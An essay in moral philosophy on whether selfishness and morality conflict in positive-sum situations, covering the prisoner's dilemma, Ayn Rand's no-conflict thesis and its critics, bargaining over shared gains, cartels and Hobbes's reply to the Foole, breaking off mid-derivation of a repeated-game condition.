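# Do selfishness and morality conflict when everyone can gain?

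## What selfishness, morality and positive-sum mean

One of the oldest questions in moral philosophy is whether doing right is good for the person who does it. Hull's *How Can Morality Be In My Interest?* traces it back at least to Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon asks Socrates whether justice is valuable in itself or only because society rewards it. Glaucon imagines a ring that makes its wearer invisible, and so free to do wrong without penalty. Most people assume that acting morally sometimes leaves them worse off. Some philosophers and essayists deny this, or nearly do. They think morality and self-interest mostly just seem to conflict, because people overlook arrangements from which everyone gains. Some versions of this view are much stronger than others, and part of the dispute is verbal, since writers use "self-interest" and "selfish" to mean different things.

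A mechanic inspects a customer's car and finds nothing wrong with it. The mechanic could bill for a repair anyway, and the customer could not tell. If the customer lives around the corner, an honest answer gives up the price of one repair but may well bring in years of further work. But if the garage is beside a motorway exit and the customer lives three hundred kilometres away, the customer will never come back and never find out. The honest mechanic then loses the price of a repair and gains nothing later to make up for it.

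There is only thin evidence that real garages respond to this difference. Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, used the German Automobile Association's checks on 124 garages and treated closeness to a motorway as a sign of few repeat customers. Garages near a motorway more often charged for repairs they had not made. However, only six of the 124 overcharged at all, and in the journal version Rasch and Waibel (2018) summarise their finding as an effect of competition, with reputation only among the controls. They also discuss an earlier study by Schneider, who visited garages undercover and found that needless repairs were common, but found no evidence that reputation reduced them. It is therefore safer to use the two cases to illustrate what a mechanic stands to gain or lose than to describe what mechanics do.

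### Self-interest, selfishness and morality

A person's self-interest is what makes their life go well over its whole length, so a visit to the dentist is in the patient's interest even though it spoils the afternoon. Finlay (2007), in *Too Much Morality*, uses nearly this definition. In that paper, an act is good for me to the degree that it promotes a life that goes well overall, and I ought to do it from the point of view of self-interest if no other available act promotes such a life better.

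Philosophers disagree about what a good life consists in (pleasure, satisfied desires, and goods such as knowledge are the usual candidates), but any account of self-interest used here has to allow for sacrifice, meaning an act that leaves the agent worse off over a whole life than an available alternative would. Self-interest therefore can't be defined as whatever a person most wants, all things included. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the others with one who pushes someone else onto it to save himself. Each does what he most wants to do, so under that definition both are equally selfish, which can't be what people have in mind when they ask whether morality would leave them worse off. Under the account used here, the soldier who covers the grenade makes a sacrifice if living on would have been better for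 him.

Selfishness, unlike self-interest, is a lack of concern for others' interests except as means to one's own. The dental patient acts from self-interest but is not selfish. Finlay gives the example of a passenger who stops a terrorist from bombing the passenger's own flight. The act is in the passenger's interest and morally right, and it doesn't require indifference to the other people on board. A person can also be selfish against his or her own interest, for example by treating friends as conveniences and ending up with none. Finlay adds that infants are a standard example of selfishness, although they have no concept of a self to be interested in.

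Writers use "self-interest" in different ways, which causes confusion. Hull takes it to mean following one's own interests regardless of those of others, which is close to the meaning of "selfishness" above. Under this definition, self-interest and morality exclude each other. A reader who assumes it will think that a writer who says the two agree is contradicting a truism. Finlay suspects that many people who ask about morality and self-interest have selfish interests in mind.

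Morality here has Hull's minimal meaning, which is some constraint on the pursuit of one's own interests out of regard for the interests of others. Keeping a promise that has become a nuisance is an example, and so is the mechanic's honest bill. Kantians and utilitarians can both accept this description, though they disagree about which constraint and why. Some writers use the word more broadly, for whatever a person has most reason to do, but Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, points out that it then makes no sense to ask why one should be moral. Hooker also separates the best justified morality from the morality that most people in a society accept. People resent, distrust and ostracise those who break the accepted code, whether or not it is a good one. So a person may benefit from conforming to a bad code, but this would not show that being moral is in that person's interest.

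### Conflict of motives and conflict of acts

Finlay observes that the claim that morality and self-interest conflict is ambiguous. It may mean that the motives exclude each other, so that insofar as I am acting for your sake, I am not acting for mine. Or it may mean that what I morally ought to do is not what is best for me. Finlay accepts that the motives are distinct in kind, but allows that a single act can have both. Their being distinct does not imply that morality and self-interest require different acts. A mechanic who bills honestly only to keep a customer does the right thing from a self-interested motive. Hull makes a similar point about outcomes. It is right that an innocent man goes free, whatever anyone intended, even if he is freed only because a villain made a mistake.

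The claim that self-interest and morality never really conflict is about acts rather than motives. Someone can believe that honesty benefits honest people without believing that they are honest for that reason. Nor does the claim depend on psychological egoism, the theory that each person's only ultimate aim is their own welfare, since an act can benefit someone who was not aiming at that. Finlay takes nearly the opposite view of the acts themselves. He holds that what we morally ought to do is seldom what is best for us, because there are always people in desperate need whom we could be helping.

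### Zero-sum and positive-sum

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, a situation is zero-sum if one party's gain is always another's equal loss. Two people who want to eat the same apple are in a zero-sum situation, at least with respect to the apple. A situation is positive-sum if some outcome leaves every party better off than no deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. If they swap, both are better off. We can see this without comparing Bill's pleasure with Rose's or adding the two together.

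Many situations are both positive-sum and zero-sum, as Davidai and Tepper remark in *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* (2023). Suppose that a used car is worth €4,000 to its owner and €6,000 to a buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so the situation is positive-sum. But once they are going to trade, their interests over the price are opposed, because every extra €100 the buyer pays goes to the seller. A "win-win" outcome is better for each party than some baseline, so the term tells us very little unless the baseline is specified. A sale at €4,100 is win-win compared with no sale, but compared with a sale at €5,000 it is a €900 loss for the seller.

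Psychologists have found that people miss mutual gains. According to Davidai and Ongis (2019), purely zero-sum situations are rare, yet many people see other situations as zero-sum. Vazquez-Olivieri, Kricheli-Katz and Keysar (2025), in *Zero-sum beliefs across age and generations*, call such beliefs pervasive. Davidai and Tepper review findings that people tend to think buyers are less likely than sellers to benefit from a sale, and that students who have seen many high grades given out expect the next one to be lower. These findings support the no-conflict view's claim that people overlook mutual gains. They don't support the rest of the view, because a situation can offer everyone a gain and still reward a person who takes more than their share.

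### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of such a situation is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the Rand Corporation around 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners. A prosecutor offers a deal to each of two accomplices held in separate cells. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get heavier sentences if both confess than if both stay silent.

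The cap example has the same structure, and it is easier to see how morality might matter there. Suppose Bill and Rose have promised to swap caps by post. Each must decide whether to send a cap without knowing what the other has done, nobody will enforce the promise, and they will never deal with each other again. We can score each result by how well it serves a person's self-interest: 5 for having both caps, 3 for having only the cap they prefer, 1 for having only the cap they started with, and 0 for having none.

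| | Bill sends | Bill keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Rose sends | Rose 3, Bill 3 | Rose 0, Bill 5 |
| Rose keeps | Rose 5, Bill 0 | Rose 1, Bill 1 |

If Bill sends his cap, Rose gets 3 by sending hers and 5 by keeping it. If Bill keeps his, she gets 0 by sending hers and 1 by keeping it. So she does better by keeping her cap in either case, and she can work this out from her own payoffs alone. Bill faces the same payoffs. If both reason this way, both keep their caps ("defect") and get 1 each. If both sent them ("cooperated"), they would get 3 each. When both keep their caps, neither can do better by switching alone, because whoever sent a cap would drop from 1 to 0.

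A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With these numbers, each player also gains more from the other's cooperation than they lose by cooperating. Rose gains 3 from Bill sending his cap if she sends hers and 4 if she doesn't, but she loses only 2 by sending hers if he sends his and 1 if he doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this property led the philosopher David Gauthier to put the game at the centre of his moral theory.

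The argument holds only if the payoffs include everything Rose and Bill care about. If cheating Bill would bother Rose so much that having both caps was worth only 2 to her, she would do better to send hers whenever Bill sent his, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. The same is true if Bill could find her and retaliate. So showing that defection is the better choice in the table doesn't show that any real situation has those payoffs.

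### What "no conflict" can mean

Bill and Rose both gain if both keep their word, but each gains by breaking it. The claim that morality and self-interest agree could mean that each person gains when everyone acts morally, or that each person gains by acting morally. Econlib (2011) describes a debate over the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand's ideas in which a speaker slid from the first meaning to the second. The speaker argued that you should respect others' rights out of self-interest, because you are better off living in a society that respects rights. Econlib replies that one could just as well argue that staying in your seat at a concert is in your interest because you benefit when the whole audience stays seated. You may see better if you alone stand up.

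Gauthier (1967), in *Morality and Advantage*, used this gap to describe what a moral system might be: a set of principles that leaves everyone better off if everyone acts on it, but requires some people to accept losses that are never made up to them. One example is a rule that everyone must always tell the truth. Each person may gain more from the honesty of others than he or she loses by being honest. But the rule also applies when nobody could detect a lie and one person's honesty has no effect on anyone else's, and telling the truth can then be a plain loss to the speaker. Gauthier also gives the example of two nations that have agreed to disarm. A nation that considers only its immediate interest may decide to cheat. A prudent nation sees that the other will rearm too if it detects the cheating, so it disarms in the open and cheats in secret. Yet both nations may be better off if both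 also disarm where cheating would go undetected, and prudence alone will not lead them to do that.

Whether following rules is in a person's interest also depends a good deal on the baseline. Hull writes that following a general system of rules is in each individual's overall interest. This is plausible if the alternative is a society without such rules, but much less plausible if the alternative is that everyone else follows the rules and I quietly do not. Bloomfield (2019), in *Moral Point of View*, describes a free rider who wants exactly that and hopes everyone else will be fair and altruistic because such people are easier to exploit.

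A person's dispositions, the settled ways he or she tends to choose, fall between single acts and rules for everyone. Hooker describes what he calls the Paradox of Self-interest: people will probably have richer lives if they care about some things other than their own good so strongly that they sometimes do what they know is worse for themselves. If that is right, a disposition such as honesty can be good for a person even if some of the acts it leads to are not.

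The claims also vary in strength. One can hold that self-interest and morality never conflict, that they usually do not, or that people could arrange matters so that they would not. Gauthier's two nations have good reason to try to arrange matters this way. Each gains by letting the other inspect it, because keeping the pact is prudent for both once neither can cheat unseen. A person can believe that institutions might prevent conflicts between self-interest and morality while thinking that such conflicts are common now. Gauthier warns that it may not be possible to make every breach detectable.

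Two combinations of level and strength matter most. The strong no-conflict claim is that the interests of rational people never conflict, with each other or with morality. Its best-known source is Rand's *The “Conflicts” of Men’s Interests*, which defends the principle that "there are no conflicts of interests among rational men", even when two of them apply for the same job. Rand restricts it to rational people in a free society, and judges their interests over a lifetime and not by what they happen to want. The weak no-conflict claim is that acting morally is usually, or as a lifelong policy, the best bet for oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism gives the usual argument, which is that everyone needs the cooperation of others for goods such as defence and friendship, and people who break their promises whenever it suits them will soon find that nobody accepts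 their promises.

Someone who holds the weak claim can grant that the honest mechanic at the motorway garage lost money that afternoon and was worse off for it, since a good bet sometimes loses. Evidence that such afternoons are common, or that people who exploit them live better on the whole, would count against the weak claim. If the mechanic is rational and the society is free, a defender of the strong claim must show that the money was never in the mechanic's interest.

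## The claim that rational interests never conflict

Rand's defence of the strong no-conflict claim begins with the case that most people would bring against it. Two people apply for the same job and only one can have it, so it looks as though one gains what the other loses. In the 1962 essay, Rand answers that anyone who sees a conflict here has a mistaken idea of what an interest is. She arranges her answer under the headings of reality, context, responsibility and effort, but it is easier to test as five premises:

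1. Wanting something does not make it good for you. A desire shows where your interest lies only if it holds up against everything else you know and value.
2. Interests concern a whole lifetime, so one defeat does not show that a person's interests have suffered.
3. People produce wealth, jobs and other good things. They do not divide up a fixed stock of them, so one person's gain need not be another's loss.
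4. Competition is in the interest of everyone who takes part, including whoever loses a particular round.
5. Nobody's interests suffer when they fail to get something they had no right to.

When two people apply for the same job, each wants it, but this does not show that either deserves it or that missing it would damage him. Both need a firm that can hire someone, and Rand thinks that a firm which could only ever find one applicant would have to close, so it is in their interest to have rivals. The loser can try elsewhere, because in her view a rational person may need a job but never one particular job. And if the employer chose rationally, the winner earned the job and the loser lost nothing that was his. Rand treats rivals in love the same way. A woman who chooses one man takes nothing from the other, who could not have had what his rival earned.

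The claim covers only rational people in a free society, which narrows it considerably. Rand means pure capitalism, in which people deal with one another only by consent and can avoid the irrational. Roderick Long, a philosopher who shares much of her outlook, notes in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, a 2010 symposium on Rand, that by her own admission no such society seems ever to have existed. So even if the claim is true, the interests of people alive today may still conflict. The restriction also lets a defender easily answer most counterexamples by blaming somebody's irrationality or a bad law. A useful counterexample must therefore involve rational people who deal with one another freely.

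### Do the premises support the conclusion?

People can want things that are bad for them, such as cigarettes, so a desire is not necessarily an interest. But some of the things people want are good for them, and two people can want the same one, so this distinction alone does not show that rational interests never conflict. Rand tries to close this gap by arguing that a rational person does not pursue contradictory goals, such as eating a cake and still having it. However, if Ann and Ben each want to eat the cake, neither has a contradictory goal, even though only one of them can succeed.

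Neera Badhwar, a philosopher who admires a good deal in Rand, makes a related point in Cato Unbound's *The Conflict of Rational Interests* (2010). The no-conflict claim assumes that rational wants must be consistent with one another, as true beliefs must be, and she sees no good reason to believe this. It can be true both that a job would be good for Ann and that it would be good for Ben, even though only one of them can have it.

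Judging interests over a lifetime removes many apparent conflicts. A rejected applicant who finds an equally good job next month has lost very little. But Badhwar describes two equally good candidates, one of whom loses and spends several years in a job so awful that it takes the joy out of work. Those years still count when interests are judged over a lifetime. Badhwar has seen such ties more than once and thinks people then invent reasons for ranking the candidates, so the employer need not have had a real reason to prefer the winner. Douglas Rasmussen, another participant, uses himself and Long as the example in Cato Unbound's *Neither Stoicist Nor Putnam-Wittgensteinian* (2010). If a university were considering only the two of them for an endowed chair, it would be better for each if he got it and the other did not. Rand can say that no job is irreplaceable, but the replacement may be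 much worse.

Badhwar also describes a couple whose best careers lie in different cities. Each wants the other to flourish and both want to live together, so neither is selfish, but they can't satisfy all of their interests. Long replies that nobody promised that people could satisfy every rational desire. That seems right, but Long thereby concedes that two people who reason well and wish each other well can still have to choose whose career will suffer.

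The premise about production is the most valuable part of Rand's argument, since it corrects the zero-sum beliefs that psychologists have documented. Thomas (2009), in *Sidebar*, gives a later version from Objectivism, Rand's name for her philosophy. He writes that before industrial capitalism, seeking wealth meant trying to rob others, whereas now people mostly get it by making things. He adds that countries with more economic and political freedom tend to have longer-lived, happier and richer citizens. This is a correlation between national averages, so many individuals could still lose. Builders' ability to produce more houses also does not help two buyers who both want the same house this week.

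Thomas grants that people's particular goals conflict. A home buyer hopes everyone else will stay away from the houses he likes, a driver stuck in traffic would be home already if the other drivers had stayed off the road, and a bankrupt chain's closing sale is good for shoppers while its stockholders are ruined. He concludes that people's interests still harmonise at the level of "live-and-let-prosper". This amounts to saying that the same general rules suit everyone, but two people could agree on every rule of the housing market and still bid against each other in every auction.

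Whether competition benefits the loser depends on what we compare losing with. Suppose we score an applicant's life at 2 if he lives in an economy with no competing firms or workers, at 10 if he gets this job, and at 6 if he loses it and takes the next best one. Competition is in his interest even if he loses, because 6 is more than 2. But he would have had 10 if his rival had not applied. Rand's point about the firm that would have to close shows that employers need a supply of workers, but not that this employer needed this rival to apply. Thomas argues similarly that Olympic athletes would rather face strong opponents than have no Games, which is no doubt true, but the silver medallist would still have preferred to win.

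The argument depends most on its premise about rights, but that premise concerns whether the loser has been wronged, not whether he is worse off. When he fails to get what never belonged to him, Rand writes, this "can hardly be described as 'sacrificing his interests.'" Suppose an aunt may leave her house to either of two nephews. Neither has a right to it, so the one who gets nothing has no complaint against anybody, but he is still worse off than he would have been with the house. Similarly, the rejected lover could not have had the woman's love, given what she felt, but his life might still have gone better if she had felt otherwise.

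Rand could insist that a person's interests include only what he has a right to. The claim that rational interests never conflict would then mean that rights never conflict. That may well be true, but it would no longer imply that respecting rights is good for the person who respects them, which is what an egoist needs to know.

### Long's narrower claim

Long thinks that Badhwar and Rasmussen are attacking something more extreme than Rand meant. In his contribution to Cato Unbound, he grants that the outcome best for me may be incompatible with the outcome best for you. He calls a conflict "fundamental" only if I would benefit from suppressing your interests in an immoral way. Each applicant, on this account, should rank the possibilities as follows, from best to worst:

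1. I get the job by moral means.
2. The other person gets it by moral means.
3. The other person gets it by immoral means.
4. I get it by immoral means.

Preferring the first outcome to the second is a conflict in the ordinary sense, and Long accepts it. But he denies that an applicant who can't have the first outcome has any interest in moving to the fourth.

Badhwar replies that she mostly agrees with this, apart from some tragic cases, but doubts that it is all Rand meant. Rasmussen says Long has conceded that "righteous conflicts" exist. Rand's text seems to support Badhwar and Rasmussen. She asks whether the two job applicants in her example have a conflict of interests at all, and answers that missing the job need not damage the loser's interests. Neither applicant is considering fraud.

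So Long gives up the part of the strong no-conflict claim about the interests of different people but keeps the part about interest and morality, on which immoral gains are never worth having. This position is more plausible, and it is the one that matters most to someone wondering whether to behave well.

### The prudent predator

The obvious test of this claim is a person who is honest and productive most of the time but robs or defrauds others when the gain is large and the risk is small. In the debate over Rand, this person is called the prudent predator. The philosopher Michael Huemer has pressed the prudent predator objection for years, including in *Egoism and Prudent Predation* (2004), a rejoinder to Michael Young.

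The predator is a special problem for Rand because two of her views are in tension. As an ethical egoist, she thinks each person should do what best serves his own interests. She also holds that every individual is an end in himself, whom others may not sacrifice. Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, considers two meanings of "end in himself". If Smith's life is an end only for Smith, that gives Jones no reason not to use Smith for Jones's benefit. But if Smith's life is an end for everybody, Jones ought to care about it for its own sake, and egoism is false.

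The no-conflict claim would solve this problem for Rand, because if using Smith never benefits Jones, the egoist and the defender of rights will always recommend the same act. Huemer says most Objectivists retreat to this claim. In Cato Unbound's *Why Ayn Rand?* (2010), he writes that it would be wonderful if someone could prove it, but that actual arguments for it are hard to find. In his earlier *Is Benevolent Egoism Coherent?*, he examined several of Rand's arguments against sacrificing others and found that each relied on either implausible factual assumptions or assumptions that conflict with egoism.

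He has a second argument that doesn't depend on how often predation benefits the predator. If egoism is true, then a person who could gain a net benefit worth a dime by torturing and killing 500 people ought to do it. Clearly nobody ought to do that, so egoism is false. A defender may reply that such a case could never arise, since the killer would always lose more than a dime. But the premise is conditional, so a defender who gives this reply must still accept that the killing would be right if the killer did gain on balance. The argument counts against egoism as a theory of what makes acts right. It doesn't address the no-conflict claim, which is that predators do in fact lose.

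Defenders of Rand have offered several reasons to think that rational interests never conflict. One is that a producer's life is better. *Virtue and the Realization of Human Life* (2010), in The Objective Standard, responds to the allegation that bureaucrats who live off public money seem to do well out of force by asking whether they might be happier as producers. Perhaps they would, but the prudent predator is already a producer and is only deciding whether to add one theft to an otherwise productive life.

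Another reason is that predators depend on their victims. If most people preyed on each other, nobody would last long. Badhwar and Long agree in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010), but observe that this does not rule out a few predators surviving in a society of producers. Rand sometimes admits that they can, by "hitch-hiking" on productive people. Badhwar says more bluntly in Cato Unbound's *Yes, We Can Get Along, We Can Even Agree Quite a Bit* (2010) that prudent free-riding is one way of reasoning well as a means to survival. She agrees with Huemer on this point, but unlike him, she thinks Rand has a better argument available, one that begins from happiness.

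Rand's novels suggest how that argument might go. Badhwar and Long summarise her view as being that a deceiver is either caught in the end or lives in fear of it, comes to depend on the people he fools, and has to keep suppressing what he knows about himself. In *Egoism Explained*, a review of a book by the Objectivist philosopher Tara Smith, Hsieh reports a more careful version, in which a single immoral act may not destroy a person's self-esteem but puts it at risk by making further ones more likely. Hsieh admires the book but finds its treatment of the psychological effects of breaking one's principles inadequate.

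These are claims about what usually happens to people, and how often undetected cheating ends badly is an empirical question. The strong claim is true only if it always ends badly. Badhwar thinks this is psychologically unrealistic, because everyone she knows well enough to judge has acted wrongly more than once without their character collapsing.

Long gives a different answer that doesn't rely on consequences. He distinguishes two views that he finds mixed together in Rand. On the instrumental view, virtue is a strategy for getting something else, such as a long life. Long thinks this can't support a principled commitment to honesty. Working for a living is a better plan than searching the gutter for lottery tickets, but if you see a winning ticket there, you have no reason to leave it. In the same way, someone who is honest only because honesty usually benefits them has no reason to pass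 up a safe fraud. On the constitutive view, virtue is part of living well. The theft itself then makes the predator's life worse, whether or not anyone finds out.

This does make it impossible to get the whole of a good life by immoral means, but it doesn't show that an immoral act always leaves a person worse off, because a good life has other parts. Badhwar's cases come from Solzhenitsyn's account of the Soviet camps. A prisoner must cooperate with the authorities or watch them torture his daughter, and they have made sure that he can't kill himself first. If he does right and refuses, he may permanently lose the capacity to enjoy anything. Long answers that a person who escapes such suffering by committing an injustice has an objectively even worse life, although it might feel better. Badhwar replies that this assumes what Long needs to show, that acting virtuously always matters more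 to a person's happiness than everything else put together. Some wrongs are forgivable and people recover from them, but a person who loses the capacity for joy in this way never regains it.

Badhwar's argument seems stronger than Long's. Health is also part of a good life, but nobody infers that a person can never gain overall by giving up a little of it. Long needs a reason to treat virtue differently, and the fact that virtue is part of a good life isn't enough alone. Huemer would add that phrases such as the life "proper to a rational being" don't help. He complains that Rand never gives a criterion for what is proper, so a defender can always call the predator's life improper and count that as a loss.

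### Does every dispute have a solution that all prefer?

Another circle of writers makes the related claim that people in any disagreement can find a "common preference", an idea they usually credit to the physicist David Deutsch. Alan Forrester explains in *Common preferences are possible* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2014) that the parties change their preferences until they agree about what to do and neither has any criticism of the plan. This is supposed to be better than a compromise, in which each accepts something he likes less than what he first wanted. Rustom (2012) combines this idea with Rand's in *Is selfishness immoral?*. He writes that people in any conflict can reach a common preference so that nobody loses, and he calls the pursuit of such outcomes rational selfishness.

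The fullest argument is by Sarah Fitz-Claridge, who writes for a movement that opposes coercing children. In Taking Children Seriously's *A discussion about whether problems are solvable* (1997), she reports that parents who stop imposing their will often find solutions they had thought impossible. A strong conviction that no solution exists is therefore weak evidence that none does, and people should be slower to claim that their interests conflict.

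She then argues that if only 53% of problems were soluble, we would need to explain why it was 53% and why the rest were not, whereas the theory that all problems are soluble leaves no such puzzle. But some disputes have no solution that everyone prefers simply because two people need the same thing and there is only one of it.

Suppose two strangers will each die tomorrow without a heart transplant, and the hospital has one suitable heart. Each proposes that he should get it. Fitz-Claridge says a real solution must be an outcome that each party prefers to his own initial proposal. If each patient wants to live, and rightly thinks that living is in his interest, there is no such outcome. Her usual reply is that people can create new options and change their preferences. Surgeons may some day have artificial hearts for everyone who needs one, but these patients have only until tomorrow. A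 father might prefer that his daughter get the heart, but two strangers need not feel this way about each other, and it is hard to see what mistake in reasoning they would be making if they didn't.

Forrester advises people who run out of time to choose among the remaining options by a method nobody objects to, such as flipping a coin. Both patients might agree to that and so share a preference about the procedure, which could well be the fairest one available. But the one who loses the toss dies, and he would have been better off if the other patient had not existed. Forrester says that people who decide this way should expect poor results because they have decided sloppily, but these patients are rushed because they need a heart by tomorrow, not because they are sloppy.

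Deutsch's own words from 2002, quoted by Forrester, are more cautious than the claim attributed to him. He says that finding a common preference does not entail solving any particular problem, and that progress can continue "without relying on any particular problem being solved by any particular time". This could be true even if one of the patients dies. It is a claim about how knowledge grows over the long run, and it doesn't imply that two people's interests can't conflict in the short run.

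The philosopher Jan Narveson put some simpler objections to Fitz-Claridge. He said that a driver who lets another car cross first does not get what he most prefers, which is to cross at once. Fitz-Claridge answered that the driver does prefer to wait, given all the considerations, and that the wish to cross at once is only a daydream. He may be right about the driver's state of mind, but one of those considerations is the other car, and without it the driver would have got home sooner. What a person prefers once an obstacle is there doesn't show whether the obstacle made him worse off.

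Narveson also raised the prisoner's dilemma. Fitz-Claridge replied that all the options in it are irrational, and that the only rational response is to look for better options and better preferences. This is often good advice. Bill and Rose could each post a cap to a friend who forwards the caps only when both have arrived, and then neither could gain by cheating. But if they have no such friend, they still have only the two original options, whether or not both are irrational. Fitz-Claridge says she is concerned with close personal relationships, in which people care about each other and will meet again tomorrow, and her view is most plausible there.

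### Dividing a gain

The case of the hearts is extreme, and ordinary life is full of trades from which everyone gains. But the parties to a trade still have opposed interests over the price, as the buyer and seller of the used car did. Suppose a seller values a bicycle at 60 and a buyer values it at 100. The seller gains the price minus 60 and the buyer gains 100 minus the price, so their gains always add up to 40.

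| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 5 | 35 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 95 | 35 | 5 |

The buyer and seller both do better in every row than with no sale, but no price is best for both. The seller would like 99 and the buyer would like 61, and neither has miscalculated.

Rand's premises don't settle the price. She writes that a rational person seeks neither more nor less than his own effort can earn, and that the voluntary choices of those who trade with him determine how much that is. But the buyer would voluntarily pay up to 100 and the seller would accept as little as 60, so her rule allows any price from 60 to 100. It forbids the seller to take the money by force or to lie about the bicycle's brakes. Those limits matter, but they don't determine whether he should hold out for 95.

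Other traders can narrow the range. If a second seller offers an identical bicycle for 65, the buyer has no reason to pay the first seller more than that. If instead a second buyer would pay 95, the seller has no reason to accept less. In a market with many people on both sides, there may be very little left to bargain over. But competition narrows the range by giving one party a better alternative, which usually leaves someone else worse off. When the second buyer appears, the first loses the chance to get the bicycle for 65, which is why Thomas's home buyer dreads a bidding war.

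The parties can also look for ways to enlarge the gain, and the advice to do so is sound. Suppose the seller could deliver the bicycle at a cost of 5 to himself, and delivery is worth 15 to the buyer. Delivery would raise the total gain from 40 to 50. People who treat bargaining as a pure contest may miss this gain and end up poorer. But the parties must still divide the 50 units, and each unit added to the price still goes from the buyer to the seller.

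The conflict over how to divide the gain can destroy it. Neither party knows the other's limit, so the seller has a reason to pretend that he won't go below 90, and the buyer has a reason to pretend that he can't go above 70. If both hold to these false limits, there is no sale, and they lose a joint gain of 40. It would be in their joint interest to be candid, but if only the seller admits that he would take 60, he can expect an offer of 61.

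Deutsch's objection to compromise does not help here either. Fitz-Claridge (2022), in *How is a compromise not a real solution?*, quotes him as saying that when a compromise policy fails, nobody learns anything, because nobody ever agreed with it. That worry is reasonable for policies, which can fail because they rest on a false theory. But while a price of 80 may be nobody's first choice, the bicycle works just as well as it would have at 61 or 99.

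### Deals that harm outsiders

So far, everyone affected by the trade has been a party to it. But a deal can benefit everyone who makes it and harm others, and often does. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, two accomplices who both stay silent serve less time than if both had confessed, but the public is worse off because two criminals are released sooner. Their mutual gain therefore doesn't show that morality and self-interest agree.

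A cartel, in which firms agree not to compete on price, has the same structure. Suppose two firms can each make a product for 60 per unit. A hundred customers value it at 100 each, and another hundred value it at 70. While the firms compete, the price is 62 and everybody buys. The firms earn a total profit of 400. Customers in the first group gain 38 each and those in the second gain 8 each, for a total of 4,600.

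Now the firms agree to charge 90. Only the first hundred customers buy, and the firms make 30 on each sale, or 3,000 in total. If they share the profit equally, both firms do better than they did by competing. The customers' gain falls from 4,600 to 1,000. Of the 3,600 they lose, 2,600 goes to the firms and the other 1,000 goes to nobody, because a hundred people who would have paid more than the product cost to make now go without it.

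Each firm would gain by secretly undercutting the other, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, which they have solved by trusting each other. Their agreement would be allowed under a rule that people should always look for the outcome that benefits every party to the agreement. It would also be allowed under the premise that people lose nothing when they fail to get what they had no right to, since customers have no right to a price of 62. Thomas says that interactions should aim to benefit "all the parties involved", but whether the agreement does so depends on whether customers count as involved. His traffic jam example raises the same problem, because each driver has a good reason to make the trip but slows down people he never meets.

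If the customers, who were left out of the firms' deal, could organise themselves, they could pay the firms 3,000 to go back to competing. The firms would then have 3,400 instead of the 3,000 they make as a cartel, and the customers would have 1,600 instead of 1,000. Both groups would be better off than under the cartel, but the customers would have paid 3,000 to restore the competition they had before, and the firms would have learned that forming a cartel is profitable.

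## When cheating loses in the long run

The usual argument for the weak no-conflict claim is that cheats lose other people's trust, which is worth more than what they gain by cheating. Thomas Hobbes gave an early version in *Leviathan* (1651), in reply to an imaginary opponent he called the Foole.

### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Of Other Laws of Nature* (Standard Ebooks), the Foole starts from the premise that each person has to look after his own preservation and contentment. He admits that people make covenants, or binding agreements, and that we may call it unjust to break them. But he asks why it should be against reason for someone to break one when he would gain by it. His favourite example is someone who wins a kingdom by treachery and so need not worry afterwards about what other people think of him or could do to him.

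Hobbes thinks there is no valid covenant to keep if neither side has any security that the other will perform. The question of whether to keep a promise arises when the other party has already performed, or when some power can force people to perform. Suppose Bill's cap has already arrived in the post and Rose is deciding whether to send hers. She gets 3 if she sends it and 5 if she keeps it. Zenzinger, in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, models the challenge this way, as a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. If Bill can foresee that Rose will keep her cap, he won't send his, and they will each get 1.

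Hobbes replies that an act that can be expected to destroy you is unreasonable even if some accident turns it to your benefit. He then argues that in a state of war, where no common power keeps people in check, nobody can survive without allies. A man who breaks his covenant in effect declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Others will accept him as an ally only by mistake, and he can't reasonably rely on their mistakes. Hobbes adds that a rebel can't reasonably expect to win the kingdom, and that if he does win it, he teaches others to take it from him in the same way.

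The point about luck is correct, and it fits the weak claim, which is about good bets. The rest of the reply depends on how likely a cheat is to be found out and how much he then loses. Someone who breaks an agreement secretly has not declared anything. A cheat can also sometimes rely on other people's mistakes, as the mechanic beside the motorway can rely on a customer who knows nothing about cars. In a state of war, losing one's allies may mean death, so even a small risk of exposure could be too great to take, whereas in a peaceful country an exposed cheat can often find another job or move to another town.

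Hobbes expects the sovereign's punishments to deter people in a peaceful country, but the sovereign must first discover the offence. Zenzinger adds that if people are rational enough to follow Hobbes's reply, it is not clear why they need a sovereign. He also reports Gauthier's complaint that Hobbes's covenant-keeper is just a Foole who looks further ahead, which is why Gauthier's own answer concerns dispositions.

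### How repetition makes cheating costly

With game theory, we can calculate how far ahead the Foole would need to look. Suppose Rose and Bill swap new caps every week, with the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both send, 1 each if both keep, and, if only one sends, 0 for the sender and 5 for the other. Suppose also that each follows a strategy called grim trigger, sending a cap every week until the other fails to send one, and then never sending another.

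Let δ be the weight that Rose gives to the next round compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next week counts as 0.9 today, and a payoff of 1 in two weeks counts as 0.81. The weight might measure Rose's impatience or the probability of another round. The second reading fits self-interest better, because impatience doesn't make a person's later years any less a part of their life.

If Rose always sends her cap, she gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). If she keeps her cap this week, she gets 5 now and 1 in every later week, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that honesty is at least as good when

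3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

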